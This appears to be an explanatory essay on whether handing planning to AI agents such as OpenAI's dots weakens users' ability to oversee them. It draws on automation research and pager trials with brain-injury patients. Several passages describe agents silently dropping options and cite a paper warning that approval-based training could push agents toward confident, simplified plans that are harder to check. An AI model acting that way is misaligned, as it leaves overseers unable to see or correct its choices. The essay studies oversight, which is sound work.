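# Does handing planning to AI agents erode the judgement needed to oversee them?

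## The claim and what it means to hand over planning

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. In late 2026 people use agents for everyday errands, office work and programming. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, unveiled its personal agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, dots schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and help with budgets. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* presents them as competition for Meta's agent, Muse. Voorhees, in *OpenAI’s Dots*, also mentions Grok Bot, a rival popular for running several agents at once.

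Seo (2026), a reporter for the South Korean news site iNews24, tried a dot for four days and described the result in *[체험기] "점심 약속 언제 잡을까" 물었더니…먼저 챙기는 AI 비서 '닷츠'*. Seo asked it for transport and lodging for a one-night weekend trip to the city of Gangneung. The dot looked up trains and searched lodging sites. It checked how easy each place was to reach from the station and how far it was from the sights, then narrowed the list mainly to places within reach of the station by bus. It sorted these by price and location and found the booking page.

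Since 13 November a dot can also make purchases, at least for US subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan. Every purchase requires a security check, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, Steele (2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with something like a face or fingerprint scan. Steele adds that the goal is for agents to eventually have more control. Some businesses object to agents making purchases. United Airlines, for example, has banned them from booking flights for travellers, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

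The traveller who approves the booking is both the agent's user and its overseer, the person whose job is to check the agent's plan or actions and to stop or correct them. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explicitly gives this job to users, who choose what the dot may do on its own, review its work and change its direction as it goes. Suppose the best inn in town is a short taxi ride from the station, with no bus. The agent will probably drop it from the list before the user sees anything. Anyone can check the dates and the total on the approval screen, but to notice the missing inn, the user has to think about how a person would have searched.

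Does someone who hands over a hundred such searches get worse at noticing?

### Six parts of planning

"Planning" covers several jobs, and aids differ in which of them they do. It helps to separate six. For the weekend trip they are:

- choosing the goal (a night by the sea, within some budget);
- generating the steps (a train, a bed, somebody to feed the cat);
- ordering and scheduling them (the train first, because the timetable fixes the arrival time);
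- remembering to start (booking before the cheap seats go);
- monitoring (has the inn confirmed?);
- revising when something falls through.

It is useful to compare the AI agent with two older aids, the pager and the step-by-step prompter. A pager beeps and shows a short message at a set time, such as a reminder to take a tablet. Clinicians have tried pagers with people who had trouble remembering or planning after an injury. A step-by-step prompter gives someone one instruction at a time for a task such as making tea. The table shows who does each part of the planning with each aid, though individual products vary.

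| Part of planning | With a pager | With a step-by-step prompter | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | User or carer | User or carer | User, sometimes at the agent's suggestion |
| Generating the steps | User or carer | Prompter, from a list that someone wrote beforehand | Agent |
| Ordering and scheduling | User or carer | Prompter, from the same list | Agent |
| Remembering to start | Pager | User or carer; in some devices, the prompter | Agent |
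| Monitoring | User | User; some devices also check each step | Agent watches the task, user watches the agent |
| Revising | User | User or carer | Agent, unless the user steps in |

The pager does one of the six jobs. Its wearer may well have made the plan and only need a nudge to begin. The agent does most of the jobs, leaving the user with the goal and a duty to keep watch. Even the goal is not wholly the user's. When Seo asked only which days were free for lunch, the dot pointed out that an event in the calendar required registration, which closed that day. Seo had nearly missed it. The dot's reminder also added a new task to Seo's list.

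Handing planning to an agent changes the kind of monitoring a person does, as well as the amount. People who monitor their own plan know why each step is there and which alternatives they rejected, but someone overseeing an agent has to work this out from whatever the agent displays.

Psychologists have names for most of this. *Executive function*, which covers nearly the whole list, refers to the mental processes that set goals, plan, start actions, monitor them and correct course. The registration deadline tested Seo's *prospective memory*, the ability to remember to do something later. *Cognitive offloading* means using something outside the head, such as a shopping list or a dot, to reduce the mental work of a task. According to Time (2026), notebooks, calculators and maps each took on a single mental process, while people can also have AI generate ideas and make decisions.

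That breadth worries Umberto León Domínguez, whose work Dolan (2026) summarises in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*. If a computer generates a complete plan, users miss the exercise that would have developed their executive functions. León Domínguez compares this to basketball, which nobody learns without playing. The comparison works well for skills, but it is much less clear whether it holds for something as general as executive function.

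### Skills and basic abilities

*Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a short review by four psychologists, distinguishes between skills and basic cognitive abilities, which the basketball comparison conflates. A *skill*, such as doing arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, is a learned behaviour, supported by relevant knowledge, that a person carries out to accomplish a task. A *basic cognitive ability* is a general mental capacity that many skills draw on, such as working memory (holding information in mind while using it) or selective attention.

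The review predicts that offloading will harm skills. People acquire a skill through practice, so handing the practice to an AI system "will almost certainly compromise" learning it. They also keep a skill through practice, because doing the mental work guards against forgetting. The review supports both points with two studies of people who lost access to an AI tool. In one, school pupils learning mathematics then did worse than a comparison group. In the other, doctors looking for growths in the bowel did worse than their own earlier record.

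Cash and colleagues are more hopeful about basic abilities, but their argument is indirect. Researchers have tried for years to raise these abilities by training. Trainees get better at the trained task and hardly at all at anything else, and where training does change something, it seems mostly to change how efficiently people use the capacity they have. If practice barely improves basic abilities, losing that practice may do them little harm. They rightly hedge this inference from gains to losses. Schooling does appear to produce modest changes in basic abilities, and nobody knows what would happen after decades of offloading, or if offloading began in early childhood.

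Planning seems to involve both a basic ability, the capacity to hold a goal in mind and work towards it, and skills specific to particular kinds of task. An experienced traveller knows that the last connection of the evening is a bad one to rely on, and that travel costs can cancel the saving on a cheap room an hour out of town. Such knowledge comes from planning trips, including some that went wrong. The case against handing planning to agents therefore requires only that people lose, or never acquire, the skill of planning the kinds of task they delegate, even if they can still think ahead in general.

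Cash and colleagues also leave open how offloading affects *metacognition*, people's knowledge and control of their own thinking. They say users might mistake an AI system's output for their own thought. An overseer who made that mistake would have little reason to check a plan.

### The claim in four premises

Put as an argument, the claim runs:

1. Agents take over parts of planning that their users used to practise.
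2. Planning skill declines without practice, or never forms in people who start out with an agent.
3. Catching an agent's errors takes that same skill.
4. Nothing else makes up for the loss.

So, as people hand over more planning, their oversight of agents weakens.

The argument needs all four premises, and some are better supported than others. The table above largely supports the claim that agents take over planning, but the argument also requires that users "used to practise" that planning themselves. A person whose spouse always booked the holidays loses no practice by giving the job to an agent. A user who no longer has to work out timetables may also attempt more ambitious things, and so practise choosing goals more than before.

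Cash and colleagues would predict that a skill declines without practice. But a general principle about practice does not help predict how far or how fast the skill declines, or how quickly it returns.

The third premise, that one must be able to do a thing in order to judge it, holds for only some errors in a plan. Some errors, such as a hotel booked for the wrong weekend, are visible in the result, just as diners who cannot cook can tell when food is bad. Others, such as the missing inn, are visible only to someone who can reconstruct the search. Which kind matters more in practice is an empirical question.

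The fourth premise is the most vulnerable because one good substitute would refute it. That substitute might be automatic checks, a second reviewer, or a separate skill of reading agents' plans that people learn by overseeing agents.

Oversight can also fail for reasons other than lost skill. Wood and Rebera (2026) write mainly about soldiers in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. By practical judgement they mean a trained sense of what matters in a situation and what the situation requires, which no rulebook captures. They point out that a person "in the loop", whose approval a system needs before it continues, may still be unable to step in. The person may understand the system poorly, have too many steps to follow, be too slow, or defer to the machine out of bias. A user who approves a bad booking may just be in a hurry. To support the claim,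 a study has to show that people catch fewer errors *because* they have stopped planning.

### From control rooms to AI agents

The worry predates dots by four decades. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses the people who run chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that the classic aim of automation is for machines to take over control, "planning and problem solving" from people. Designers who see the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator mostly with checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it does not.

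Bainbridge then asked what taking over requires. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level with few, smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

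Bainbridge's argument about mental skills is closer to the case of planning. People retrieve knowledge well when they use it often, and operators learn to invent strategies for unfamiliar faults only through use and feedback, which classroom teaching does not replace. She reported a concern that automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Her account, now forty-three years old, contains both parts of the second premise, that people who have the skill lose it and that their successors never develop it. Operators also keep track of what the process is doing and what they will do next. Some manual operators arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build up this picture, but a person who takes over suddenly does not have that time.

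The paper makes a further argument that is often confused with these. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, no one can check in real time that it is deciding correctly. At best the operator can judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what basis the operator can judge even that. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and it would be impossible even for an operator in perfect practice. Where an agent's work is beyond its user in this way, the user's oversight was weak from the first day, and practice would not have made it stronger. The claim about erosion concerns the other cases, in which a competent planner could have caught the error.

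*Ironies of Automation* is five pages of mostly reasoning, illustrated with small studies, some of which complicate the argument. Bainbridge cites work by Johannsen and Rouse, who found that pilots flying on autopilot reported planning in less depth in abnormal weather and similar conditions, but planning more in emergencies with the aircraft itself, apparently because the autopilot left them free to think. She did not treat the loss of skill as inevitable, because she thought operators could maintain both manual skills and the mental skills of scheduling and diagnosis by taking manual control for part of each shift or practising on simulators. In her account, the fourth premise is false wherever an employer will pay for practice. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems, which need a human least often, may need the most spending on training.

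In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper of August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and give the strongest current version of the claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". The three work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Data & Society, a research institute. They focus on people who both use and oversee an agent. These people have to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions, judging whether its steps are safe and keeping track of a long plan that moves faster than they can read. After enough approval requests, people stop paying attention to what they approve. Voorhees found a dot's early requests for access to new tools well paced and not at all annoying, and a habit of saying yes would probably begin with requests like these.

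Mitchell and colleagues argue that, over time, delegation gives people fewer occasions to gather evidence, weigh other views and doubt. Experts get rusty, and newcomers may never develop the knowledge they need to intervene. Experienced software developers already take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a problem that Bainbridge's control rooms did not have. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on users' approval, so if tired or rusty users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can push agents towards confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even harder to check.

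The paper combines two processes with different timescales. Fatigue and wandering attention set in within a session, and a rested person recovers. Skill loss develops more slowly and persists after rest. Much of the research the paper draws on concerns fatigue and attention, or people trusting a single chatbot answer too much, and neither shows that a user's planning has declined. The paper does separate the two processes in its remedies, which include breaks for fatigue and regular unaided work for skill loss. The feedback loop through training is plausible, but the paper presents it as a potential one and does not measure it.

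They also answer an objection by arguing that the effects on thinking are real but modest, and that people will adapt. Users learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they will learn the same about agents, so designing around today's findings would mean designing for a passing phase. Cash and colleagues lend this some support by suggesting that people may get more out of AI as they become skilled at working with it. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* also lends some support, though by a different argument. It starts from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers's idea that a mind includes the tools it thinks with. On this view, people have always delegated mental work to tools and benefited from it.

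Mitchell and colleagues make three replies. First, a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and following a plan as it runs is much harder than judging a web page. Second, more and more users report feeling their thinking or attention slip, and recordings of brain activity show weaker connectivity while people use a chatbot. Third, agents are changing too fast for people to adapt, and better reasoning can make some failures worse, such as an agent inventing a tool.

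The first reply is sound, but it shows that overseeing agents is hard, not that people get worse at it. The second is weak, because users' reports about their own decline are a poor measure of it, and a recording made while somebody uses a chatbot cannot show what that person can do without one. The third has some force, although faster progress might also mean fewer errors to catch. The extended mind is a fair description of a person and a notebook, but it fits oversight badly because the overseer's task is to judge the tool, whose contribution to the joint mind is in doubt.

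Neither side of this exchange has the measurement that would settle it.

### Why clinical trials bear on the claim

To measure this, researchers would record how well people plan before they have an aid (the *baseline*), let them use it for weeks or months, then take it away (*withdrawal*) and measure their planning again. For consumer agents, such results would have to come from people who have used them for a long time, and OpenAI's dots have been public for little more than two months.

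Rehabilitation researchers have given pagers, prompting devices and planning aids to people with brain injury or dementia, and in several trials they took the aid back and recorded what gains remained. A clinic with a limited stock of devices wants to know whether a patient can return one and keep the gain, which clinicians call *maintenance*. The researchers also worried about *dependence*, which means that without the aid, a person cannot do something they could do before they had it, or could have learned to do. By this definition, someone who relies on a pager every day for things they could never have managed alone is not dependent on it.

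The implications for agents depend on how patients' results after the aid is withdrawn compare with the baseline. If patients stay above it, the aid taught them something or set up a routine that continued without it. If they return to it, the aid helped while they had it and did no lasting harm. For people who could already plan, only a fall below the baseline would show the decline that the claim predicts. For beginners, even a return to baseline could hide a loss, if they would have learned to plan in the meantime without the aid.

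Unlike the traveller with a dot, the patients already had impaired planning, so their aids often filled a gap, whereas a healthy user's agent replaces an ability that worked. The aids also took over less than an agent does. The narrowest, the pager, handled only the remembering and left the rest to the wearer or a carer.

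## Pagers for people with brain injury: what they did and what remained after they were returned

Much of the research on electronic reminders for patients concerns one pager, NeuroPage. According to *Evaluation of NeuroPage* (Wilson, Evans and colleagues, 1997), an engineer in California whose son had a head injury developed it with a neuropsychologist.

### How NeuroPage worked

The patient and a member of staff first agreed on a list of messages and when to send them. Staff entered the list into a central computer, which sent each message to the pager at the agreed time. When the pager bleeped or vibrated, the wearer pressed a button to read a few words about, for example, tablets or a dentist's appointment. Pressing the button was all the wearer had to learn. A paper diary can hold the same information, but its owner has to remember to open it.

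Fish, Manly and Wilson (2007), in *Long-term compensatory treatment of organizational deficits in a patient*, consider it an advantage that office staff looked after the messages. Most other electronic aids relied partly on patients to program them, and the patient in their study, R.P., had given up an organiser of that kind.

Patients decided what the messages were for. *A randomised control trial to evaluate a paging system* (Wilson, Emslie and colleagues, 2005) reports that all participants chose their own tasks. Children also chose theirs, which ranged from going to the toilet to remembering a lunchbox or a PE kit (Emslie, Wilson and colleagues, 2006, *Can School Age Children Use a Paging System to Reduce Everyday Memory*). In a later trial, *Evaluation of NeuroPage as a memory aid for people with multiple sclerosis* (Goodwin, Lincoln and colleagues, 2018), patients with this disease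 of the brain and spinal cord and their relatives described a typical week and identified what tended to go wrong. The patients chose the wording of their messages and could change it during the trial. Medication was the most common subject.

The pager took over only remembering to start. The wearer still had to do the monitoring and revising, and the pager could make both a little harder. Fish, Wilson and Manly (2010), in *The assessment and rehabilitation of prospective memory problems*, point out that wearers could not send messages back. Someone who remembered to take their nine o'clock tablets at ten to nine could not cancel the reminder, so when it came they had to recall that they had already taken them. Staff also needed time to enter new messages, so the system usually could not remind wearers of something they decided in the morning to do that afternoon, or even the next day.

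After the early studies, a British health authority set up a nationwide NeuroPage service. Wilson, Scott and colleagues (2003) describe its first 40 clients, who were aged 14 to 81. Phones now do much of what the pager did. *Technological Memory Aid Use by People with Acquired Brain Injury* (Jamieson, Cullen and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 81 people with memory problems after a brain injury and found that 38% used reminders on a mobile phone, against about 3% in a similar survey published in 2003. *AppReminders* (Jamieson, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot trial of two reminder apps, one of them Google Calendar. The older pager studies are more useful here because the researchers kept counting completed tasks after they took the pagers back.

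### The first study, and how much of the gain remained

In the 1997 study, Wilson and colleagues followed 15 people through a period without the pager, twelve weeks with it and another period without it. All of them had serious everyday memory problems, caused in some by damaged memory and in others by trouble planning and organising after damage to the frontal lobes.

The participants completed 37.08% of their target tasks at baseline, 85.26% with the pager and 74.74% after its removal. The researchers also analysed each person's results separately. To allow for some tasks being easier than others, they estimated how much the pager improved the odds of doing each task, then averaged the estimates. All 15 people did significantly better with the pager than at baseline.

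To compare what remained in this study with what remained in others, it helps to have one number. Call it the *retained share*, the part of the gain that was still there after the pager had gone:

retained share = (after removal − baseline) / (with pager − baseline)

The 1997 group kept about 78% of its gain after returning the pagers, calculated as (74.74 − 37.08) / (85.26 − 37.08). A share of 100% would mean that patients lost nothing, 0% would mean that they returned to baseline, and a negative share would mean that they fell below it. If the claim about AI agents is right, the share should be negative for people who could already plan.

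The retained share of 78% can make the loss look smaller than it is. People in the 1997 group missed about 15% of tasks with the pager and about 25% without it, an increase of roughly 70%. If the tasks are doses of anti-seizure medication, a doctor will care more about that increase than about the retained share.

All 15 people also went through the phases in the same order, which is a bigger problem for interpreting the third phase than the second. People tend to join a study when things are going badly, and some would have improved anyway. The drop after removal suggests that the pager helped, since improvement with time would not reverse when people returned their pagers. But patients who had simply got better would also score higher at the end than at the beginning, so we can't tell from this design alone whether the pager caused any gain that remained.

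### The randomised trial

A larger trial, published in 2001 by the same Cambridge research group, dealt with much of this problem by making half of the participants wait for a pager. It included 143 people, most of them with a brain injury. After a two-week baseline, the researchers randomly assigned participants to receive a pager for seven weeks or stay on a waiting list. The first group then returned their pagers and the second group received them for another seven weeks, which is called a *crossover* design. The researchers recorded participants' success during the last two weeks of each stage, so the final figures for the pager-first group describe people who had been without a pager for five to seven weeks.

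In their later review, Fish, Wilson and Manly put the average improvement with the pager at 30%, by which they probably mean percentage points. The clearest breakdowns by stage are in the 2005 paper by Wilson and colleagues, on the 63 participants with a traumatic head injury, and in Emslie and colleagues' short report on the 12 children.

| Group in the 2001 trial | Baseline | End of first seven weeks | End of second seven weeks |
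|---|---|---|---|
| Head injury, pager first | 47.14% | 71.80% (with pager) | 67.23% (pager returned) |
| Head injury, waiting first | 47.88% | 49.05% (waiting) | 73.62% (with pager) |
| Children, pager first | 69.75% | 92.5% (with pager) | 81.5% (pager returned) |
| Children, waiting first | 43.37% | 39.25% (waiting) | 80.12% (with pager) |

Head-injury patients who waited for a pager gained about one percentage point in seven weeks, while those with pagers gained almost 25, so time and record-keeping explain little of the improvement. Those who then returned their pagers kept 20.09 of their 24.66 points, or about 81%.

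The trial gives weaker evidence about what remained than about what the pager did, because by the last stage everyone had been given a pager and there was no untreated group to compare with the people who had returned theirs. The waiting group's one-point upward drift allows a rough correction. If the pager-first group would have drifted upwards at the same rate for all fourteen weeks, about 1.2 points of their score with the pager and 2.3 points of their final score were not due to the device. Subtracting these leaves a retained share of about 76%. The correction assumes that drift is steady, which nobody checked, but it would have to be several times larger to change the overall finding.

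In the last stage, people who had returned their pager achieved 67% of their tasks, and people who were wearing one achieved 74%. The difference was statistically significant, but much smaller than the difference between people who had a pager and people who were waiting for one.

Fish, Wilson and Manly suggest that gains could outlast the pager because, for some patients, it served as training, for example by turning an intention into a routine. This is plausible, since a person who gets a message about tablets at nine every morning for seven weeks takes them about 49 times with breakfast on the table, and eventually breakfast may be enough of a reminder. A pager gets its wearer to do the task repeatedly, whereas an AI agent that reorders the prescription does the task itself. A high retained share after paging is therefore evidence about an aid that increased practice, and is not a reason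 for reassurance about aids that remove it. The losses after paging are equally poor evidence of what agents will do.

An average also doesn't show how much patients differed. A group could keep 80% of its gain because everyone kept four-fifths, or because four people in five kept all of it and the fifth lost everything. According to the same review, some patients in the trial kept the benefit, while others declined significantly once the messages stopped. Fish, Manly and colleagues (2006), in *Further investigation into the NeuroPage system for memory and planning disorders*, found bigger losses among people who had had a stroke than among those with a head injury.

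### The children

The children kept less of their gain. The pager-first group rose from 69.75% at baseline to 92.5% with the pagers, then fell to 81.5% after returning them, which was still significantly better than baseline. They kept 11.75 of the 22.75 percentage points they had gained, or about 52%.

This figure is weak evidence because the pager-first group had only four children. One child who went back to forgetting everything could account for most of the fall. The two groups also happened to start at very different levels, with the four at nearly 70% and the other eight at 43%. The four had little room to improve, so each point they lost afterwards was a larger share of their gain. The eight who waited provide better evidence of the pager's effect. Their score slipped slightly while they waited, then more than doubled with the pager, from 39.25% to 80.12%.

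The pager may also affect children differently from adults, though the trial was not designed to study this. An adult with a head injury may have packed a bag for work for twenty years before the accident, so the pager may revive an old habit. An eight-year-old packing a PE kit is still learning to remember such things, so a child could score above baseline and still have learned more slowly than they would have without the pager. The children on the waiting list offer some evidence against this, because they did not improve during seven weeks without a pager, but seven weeks is a short time in a child's development.

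### News headlines as a control

In these trials the researchers compared a pager with nothing. A pager provides information about the task, a noise at the right moment, and perhaps a feeling that somebody is monitoring them. To separate the effect of the information from the rest, Goodwin and colleagues sent 38 people with multiple sclerosis reminders for two months and texts that reminded them of nothing, mostly news and sport, for another two months, in random order. By default, these texts arrived at the same times and as often as the reminders. Almost all the participants chose to receive the messages on a phone, and only one chose a pager.

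In diaries that covered the last two weeks of each period, participants forgot about 9% of their target tasks with reminders and 31% with headlines. Being told what to do evidently helped more than the buzz alone. This result comes from the 20 people who supplied diaries for both periods. Goodwin and colleagues also compared the two conditions on thirteen measures without adjusting for the number of comparisons, because they judged this unnecessary. The strictest adjustment would divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by thirteen, lowering it to about 0.004, and the diary result, with a p-value of 0.01, would no longer be significant.

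Participants were also less distressed while they received reminders, and this result would hold after the adjustment. The difference may arise because remembering things makes life easier or because receiving headlines for two months makes it worse, and Goodwin and colleagues allow for both explanations.

The trial's main measure was the Everyday Memory Questionnaire, which asks people how often they have various lapses, from forgetting appointments to failing to recognise faces. Reminders made no difference to the average score, which was 40.3 with reminders and 40.7 with headlines on a scale that runs to 112. Relatives' own ratings showed no significant difference either. People forgot fewer of the tasks in their messages but had about as many other lapses as before. That makes sense for an aid that supplies particular reminders, but counts against the idea that wearing a pager trains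 memory in general. There was also no sign that four months of texts made general memory worse.

Goodwin and colleagues did not compare either condition with the baseline, to reduce the risk of false positives, so the trial can't show what share of the benefit remained. Many of those who had reminders first said that they continued to benefit when headlines replaced them, while others lost the benefit at once. The first group could apparently still remember what to do and needed only a prompt. The headlines could provide one, because a football score that arrived when the reminder to take tablets used to come could still bring the tablets to mind. The carryover therefore shows that some people could do without the content of the message, but not that they could do without the aid. The headlines were also a tougher comparison than silence would have been, so the reminders may have helped more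 than the gap of 22 points suggests.

There is also evidence that other prompting devices help people while they have them. Jamieson, Cullen and colleagues cite their own earlier analysis of seven group studies, with 147 participants in all, which found a combined effect of 1.27 standard deviations. That is large by the conventions of psychology. The analysis compared performance with the device to performance with usual care or a low-tech alternative such as paper, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit remains once people stop using the device.

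### George, and pagers that fail silently

One published case follows a single patient, George. Wilson, Emslie and colleagues (1999), in *George*, describe a young man with very severe memory problems, the result of a road accident several years earlier. He went through four phases: without the pager, with it, without it again, and with it again. The fourth phase makes up for part of the weakness of the 1997 design, since improvement with time is unlikely to come and go with the pager. He took to it well and was able to live independently. Wilson and colleagues put this down to the ease of using the pager, to messages that were relevant and came when he needed them, and to the prestige of carrying one. (In the 1990s a pager suggested a doctor or a businessman more than a patient.)

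The average of a group can stay well above baseline while particular people, or particular tasks, fall below it. Such a fall after the pager is removed would seem to support the claim about agents, but it could have several causes. The patient may have become dependent on the pager, having had a poor way of remembering a task and dropped it once the messages came. The people around the patient may also have changed what they do. A mother who used to remind a patient about the washing may stop once the pager does it, and may not start again when the pager goes back. The patient's score would then fall below baseline even though nothing about the patient had changed. Chance could also explain the fall, because a task that comes up once a week gives only two observations in a fortnight, and one forgotten bin day takes the score from 100% to 50%. To choose between these explanations, researchers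 would have to record the help that patients get from other people before, during and after their use of the pager.

People can also lose a pager's help while they still have the pager. If a message is never sent, the wearer gets no sign of it, because the pager is also silent when nothing is scheduled. In the multiple sclerosis trial, ten participants did not receive their messages as planned at the start, and the researchers had to begin again. Their procedure included a text two days into each period to check that the messages were arriving.

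Such failures differ from handing a pager in, because people who return a pager know it is gone. They can put their tablets next to the kettle or ask somebody to phone. People whose pager has failed without their knowledge do none of this, because they think the messages are still coming. The retained shares all come from people who had returned their pagers, so they may well overstate how people cope with a failure they don't know about. Unnoticed failures matter more to anyone who oversees an automatic aid, because nothing alerts them to the problem. One false start in one trial is too little evidence to estimate how often pager users would notice. Researchers could measure this in a trial with little extra effort by deliberately leaving out a few messages that are safe to miss.

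### How far to trust the diaries

Nearly all these percentages come from diaries that patients or their carers kept. Fish, Wilson and Manly doubt how reliable such records are, because the person keeping the diary has to remember to write down each lapse.

Such errors need not cancel out. As an invented example, suppose that a patient achieves 40% of tasks at baseline, 70% with the pager and 60% afterwards, so 67% of the gain is retained. Suppose also that regular messages help the patient remember the diary, so that lapses go unrecorded mainly in the two phases without a pager, and that this adds five percentage points to each. The recorded figures become 45%, 70% and 65%, and the retained share rises to 80%. Ordinary forgetfulness could therefore make the benefit of the pager look smaller and the part that remained look larger.

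Carers keep better records than patients, but their records may be biased, because many of them hope the pager works. The pager bleeps, so neither carers nor patients can be kept from knowing whether the patient has one.

Help from other people also makes the lasting gains hard to interpret. In the survey by Jamieson, Cullen and colleagues, 78% of people with a brain injury asked somebody to remind them of things, about twice as many as used a phone for it. A husband could learn the timetable from seven weeks of messages at fixed times as easily as his wife, the patient. If he then reminds her, the diary shows a lasting gain. The household does benefit, but the patient may remember no better than before. A gain that is still present five to seven weeks after the pager is returned may also be fading, and one measurement cannot distinguish a stable routine from a slow decline.

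The largest gap for the question of oversight is that the diaries recorded whether people did tasks they had already planned, with some help. A patient can take every tablet on time and still be unable to organise a trip to the coast or notice that two appointments clash. The researchers had no particular reason to measure whether wearers became better or worse at choosing goals and steps. The trials give good evidence that people who lose a reminder usually keep part of what it helped them to do, but almost none about whether people who lose a planner can still plan, since nobody in these trials had one.

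## Why some patients kept the benefit and others lost it

The head-injury patients in the 2001 trial kept about four-fifths of their gain after they returned their pagers. *Compensatory strategies for acquired disorders of memory and planning* (Fish, Manly, Emslie and colleagues, 2008) compared them with 36 stroke patients from the same trial. The pager helped both groups, but the stroke patients went back to their baseline once it was gone.

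Stroke patients therefore kept almost none of their gain after they stopped using the pagers. They returned to about their baseline, whereas the claim about agents predicts a fall below it. This estimate is imprecise because only patients who had their pagers first could show what happened afterwards. If the split was about even, the stroke result comes from some 18 people, too few to rule out a small remaining gain or a small loss.

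The stroke patients were also older, had been injured more recently and had poorer executive function. The groups differed in all these ways, so comparing them does not show which difference mattered. The finding within the head-injury group is more informative. Patients in that group with poorer executive function kept less of their gain, even after Fish and colleagues controlled for the demographic differences between the groups.

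### What the correlation can show

The size of the trial gives a rough lower limit for this correlation. If half of the 63 head-injury patients had pagers first, the correlation comes from about 31 people, and in a sample that small it has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant. At 0.35, executive function would account for about 12% of the variation in how much benefit patients kept (the square of the correlation). The true correlation could well be higher, although small samples tend to exaggerate the correlations that reach significance. If it is close to 0.35, it is too weak for a doctor to use in deciding which patients should hand in their pagers.

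Everyone in this analysis had a head injury, so the difference between head injury and stroke cannot explain the result. But something that accompanies poor executive function may be the real cause. A severe injury often damages memory as well, and a patient could lose the habit of taking tablets for that reason. The tasks may matter too, because patients can form a habit of taking tablets at nine every morning but not of going to a dental appointment. If patients with poorer executive function chose more of the irregular tasks, they would have kept less of the benefit however good they were at forming habits.

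*Cognitive rehabilitation for memory deficits after stroke* (2016), a Cochrane systematic review, excluded the stroke study on the grounds that the researchers had assigned patients to groups alternately, not at random. With alternate assignment, staff know which group the next patient will join and can influence, even unintentionally, who that patient is. This weakens the evidence that the pager caused the gains, probably also for the head-injury patients, who were in the same trial. It matters less for the comparison between stroke and head injury, which did not depend on random assignment.

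The same review suggests that having had a stroke is not enough, by itself, to make a benefit disappear. It combined trials of memory rehabilitation in stroke patients, most of which used training rather than external aids. Immediately afterwards, treated patients rated their everyday memory 0.36 standard deviations better than the comparison groups did. At longer follow-up the difference was 0.31. The later figure was not statistically significant, but it was only slightly smaller and came from three trials rather than seven.

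### R.P. and her pager

R.P., the patient who gave up her electronic organiser, twice lost the benefit of a pager. At 42 she had a burst aneurysm, a kind of stroke, and a complication after surgery damaged both frontal lobes, mainly the right. For three weeks she was awake but barely moved or spoke. She had worked as a school science technician. Her husband, J.P., was her full-time carer.

Her intelligence and memory were average, but she failed to act even when she knew what she had to do and wanted to do it. When Evans, Emslie and Wilson first described her in 1998, a pager was reminding her to take her medication, go to her voluntary work, wash clothes and water the plants. She could also spend 90 minutes in the bath, washing 33 parts of her body in a fixed order and starting again if she lost her place. A checklist reduced the 33 parts to eight and the time to half an hour.

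R.P. used the pager for about five years. She then exchanged it for an organiser that she programmed herself, which the couple hoped would be more flexible and make her more independent. She could program it and it helped at first, but she used it less and less and finally stopped. Fish, Manly and Wilson, in *Long-term compensatory treatment of organizational deficits*, saw her more than ten years after the original work. She was again unreliable with her medication and chores. She took five hours to get ready in the morning, much of it spent on her teeth, toiletries and glasses, so the couple could not leave the house before midday. J.P. said she would stop if asked, but "as soon as my back's turned, she'll start again".

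The researchers first checked whether her abilities had declined, and on the whole they had not. Her IQ was 98 at 50 and 97 at 60. She scored 22 out of 24 on a test of everyday memory both times, and her score on a set of executive function tests rose from 13 to 15. On individual tests, she became much worse at recalling shapes, somewhat worse at searching a map, and better at a listening task that requires sustained attention. Such swings are hard to interpret. For example, the number of words she could list by first letter rose from 11 to 21 over the ten years, then fell to 13 about six months later.

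If using an aid for years damaged basic abilities, some of the damage should have shown within those ten years. R.P.'s scores are therefore mild evidence against such damage, and they are consistent with Cash and colleagues' expectation that offloading harms skills more than basic abilities. The evidence is mild partly because R.P. had stopped using the pager years before the second assessment, so a temporary decline could have reversed by then, and partly because the pager took over the part of planning that R.P. already could not do.

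Most of the tests also failed to detect her main problem. The Hotel Test detected it best. It gives people fifteen minutes to attempt five simple jobs, such as sorting coins. Each job would take longer than fifteen minutes to finish, so people have to leave one unfinished to start another. Healthy people almost always try all five. R.P. tried two, although she could explain the aim before and after the test and the tester reminded her of it halfway through. She took this test only at 60, so there is no earlier score for comparison.

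### Giving the pager back to her

R.P. and J.P. then set three goals: to cut the morning routine to three hours, to cut the evening one from 90 minutes to 30, and for R.P. to take her medication three times a day without a prompt from J.P. Over fourteen weeks the researchers tried a new checklist and the pager separately, with breaks in between when R.P. used neither. The checklist named each stage of the routine and had a box to tick. The pager sent fourteen messages a day, including "Bath time" and "Are you ready?".

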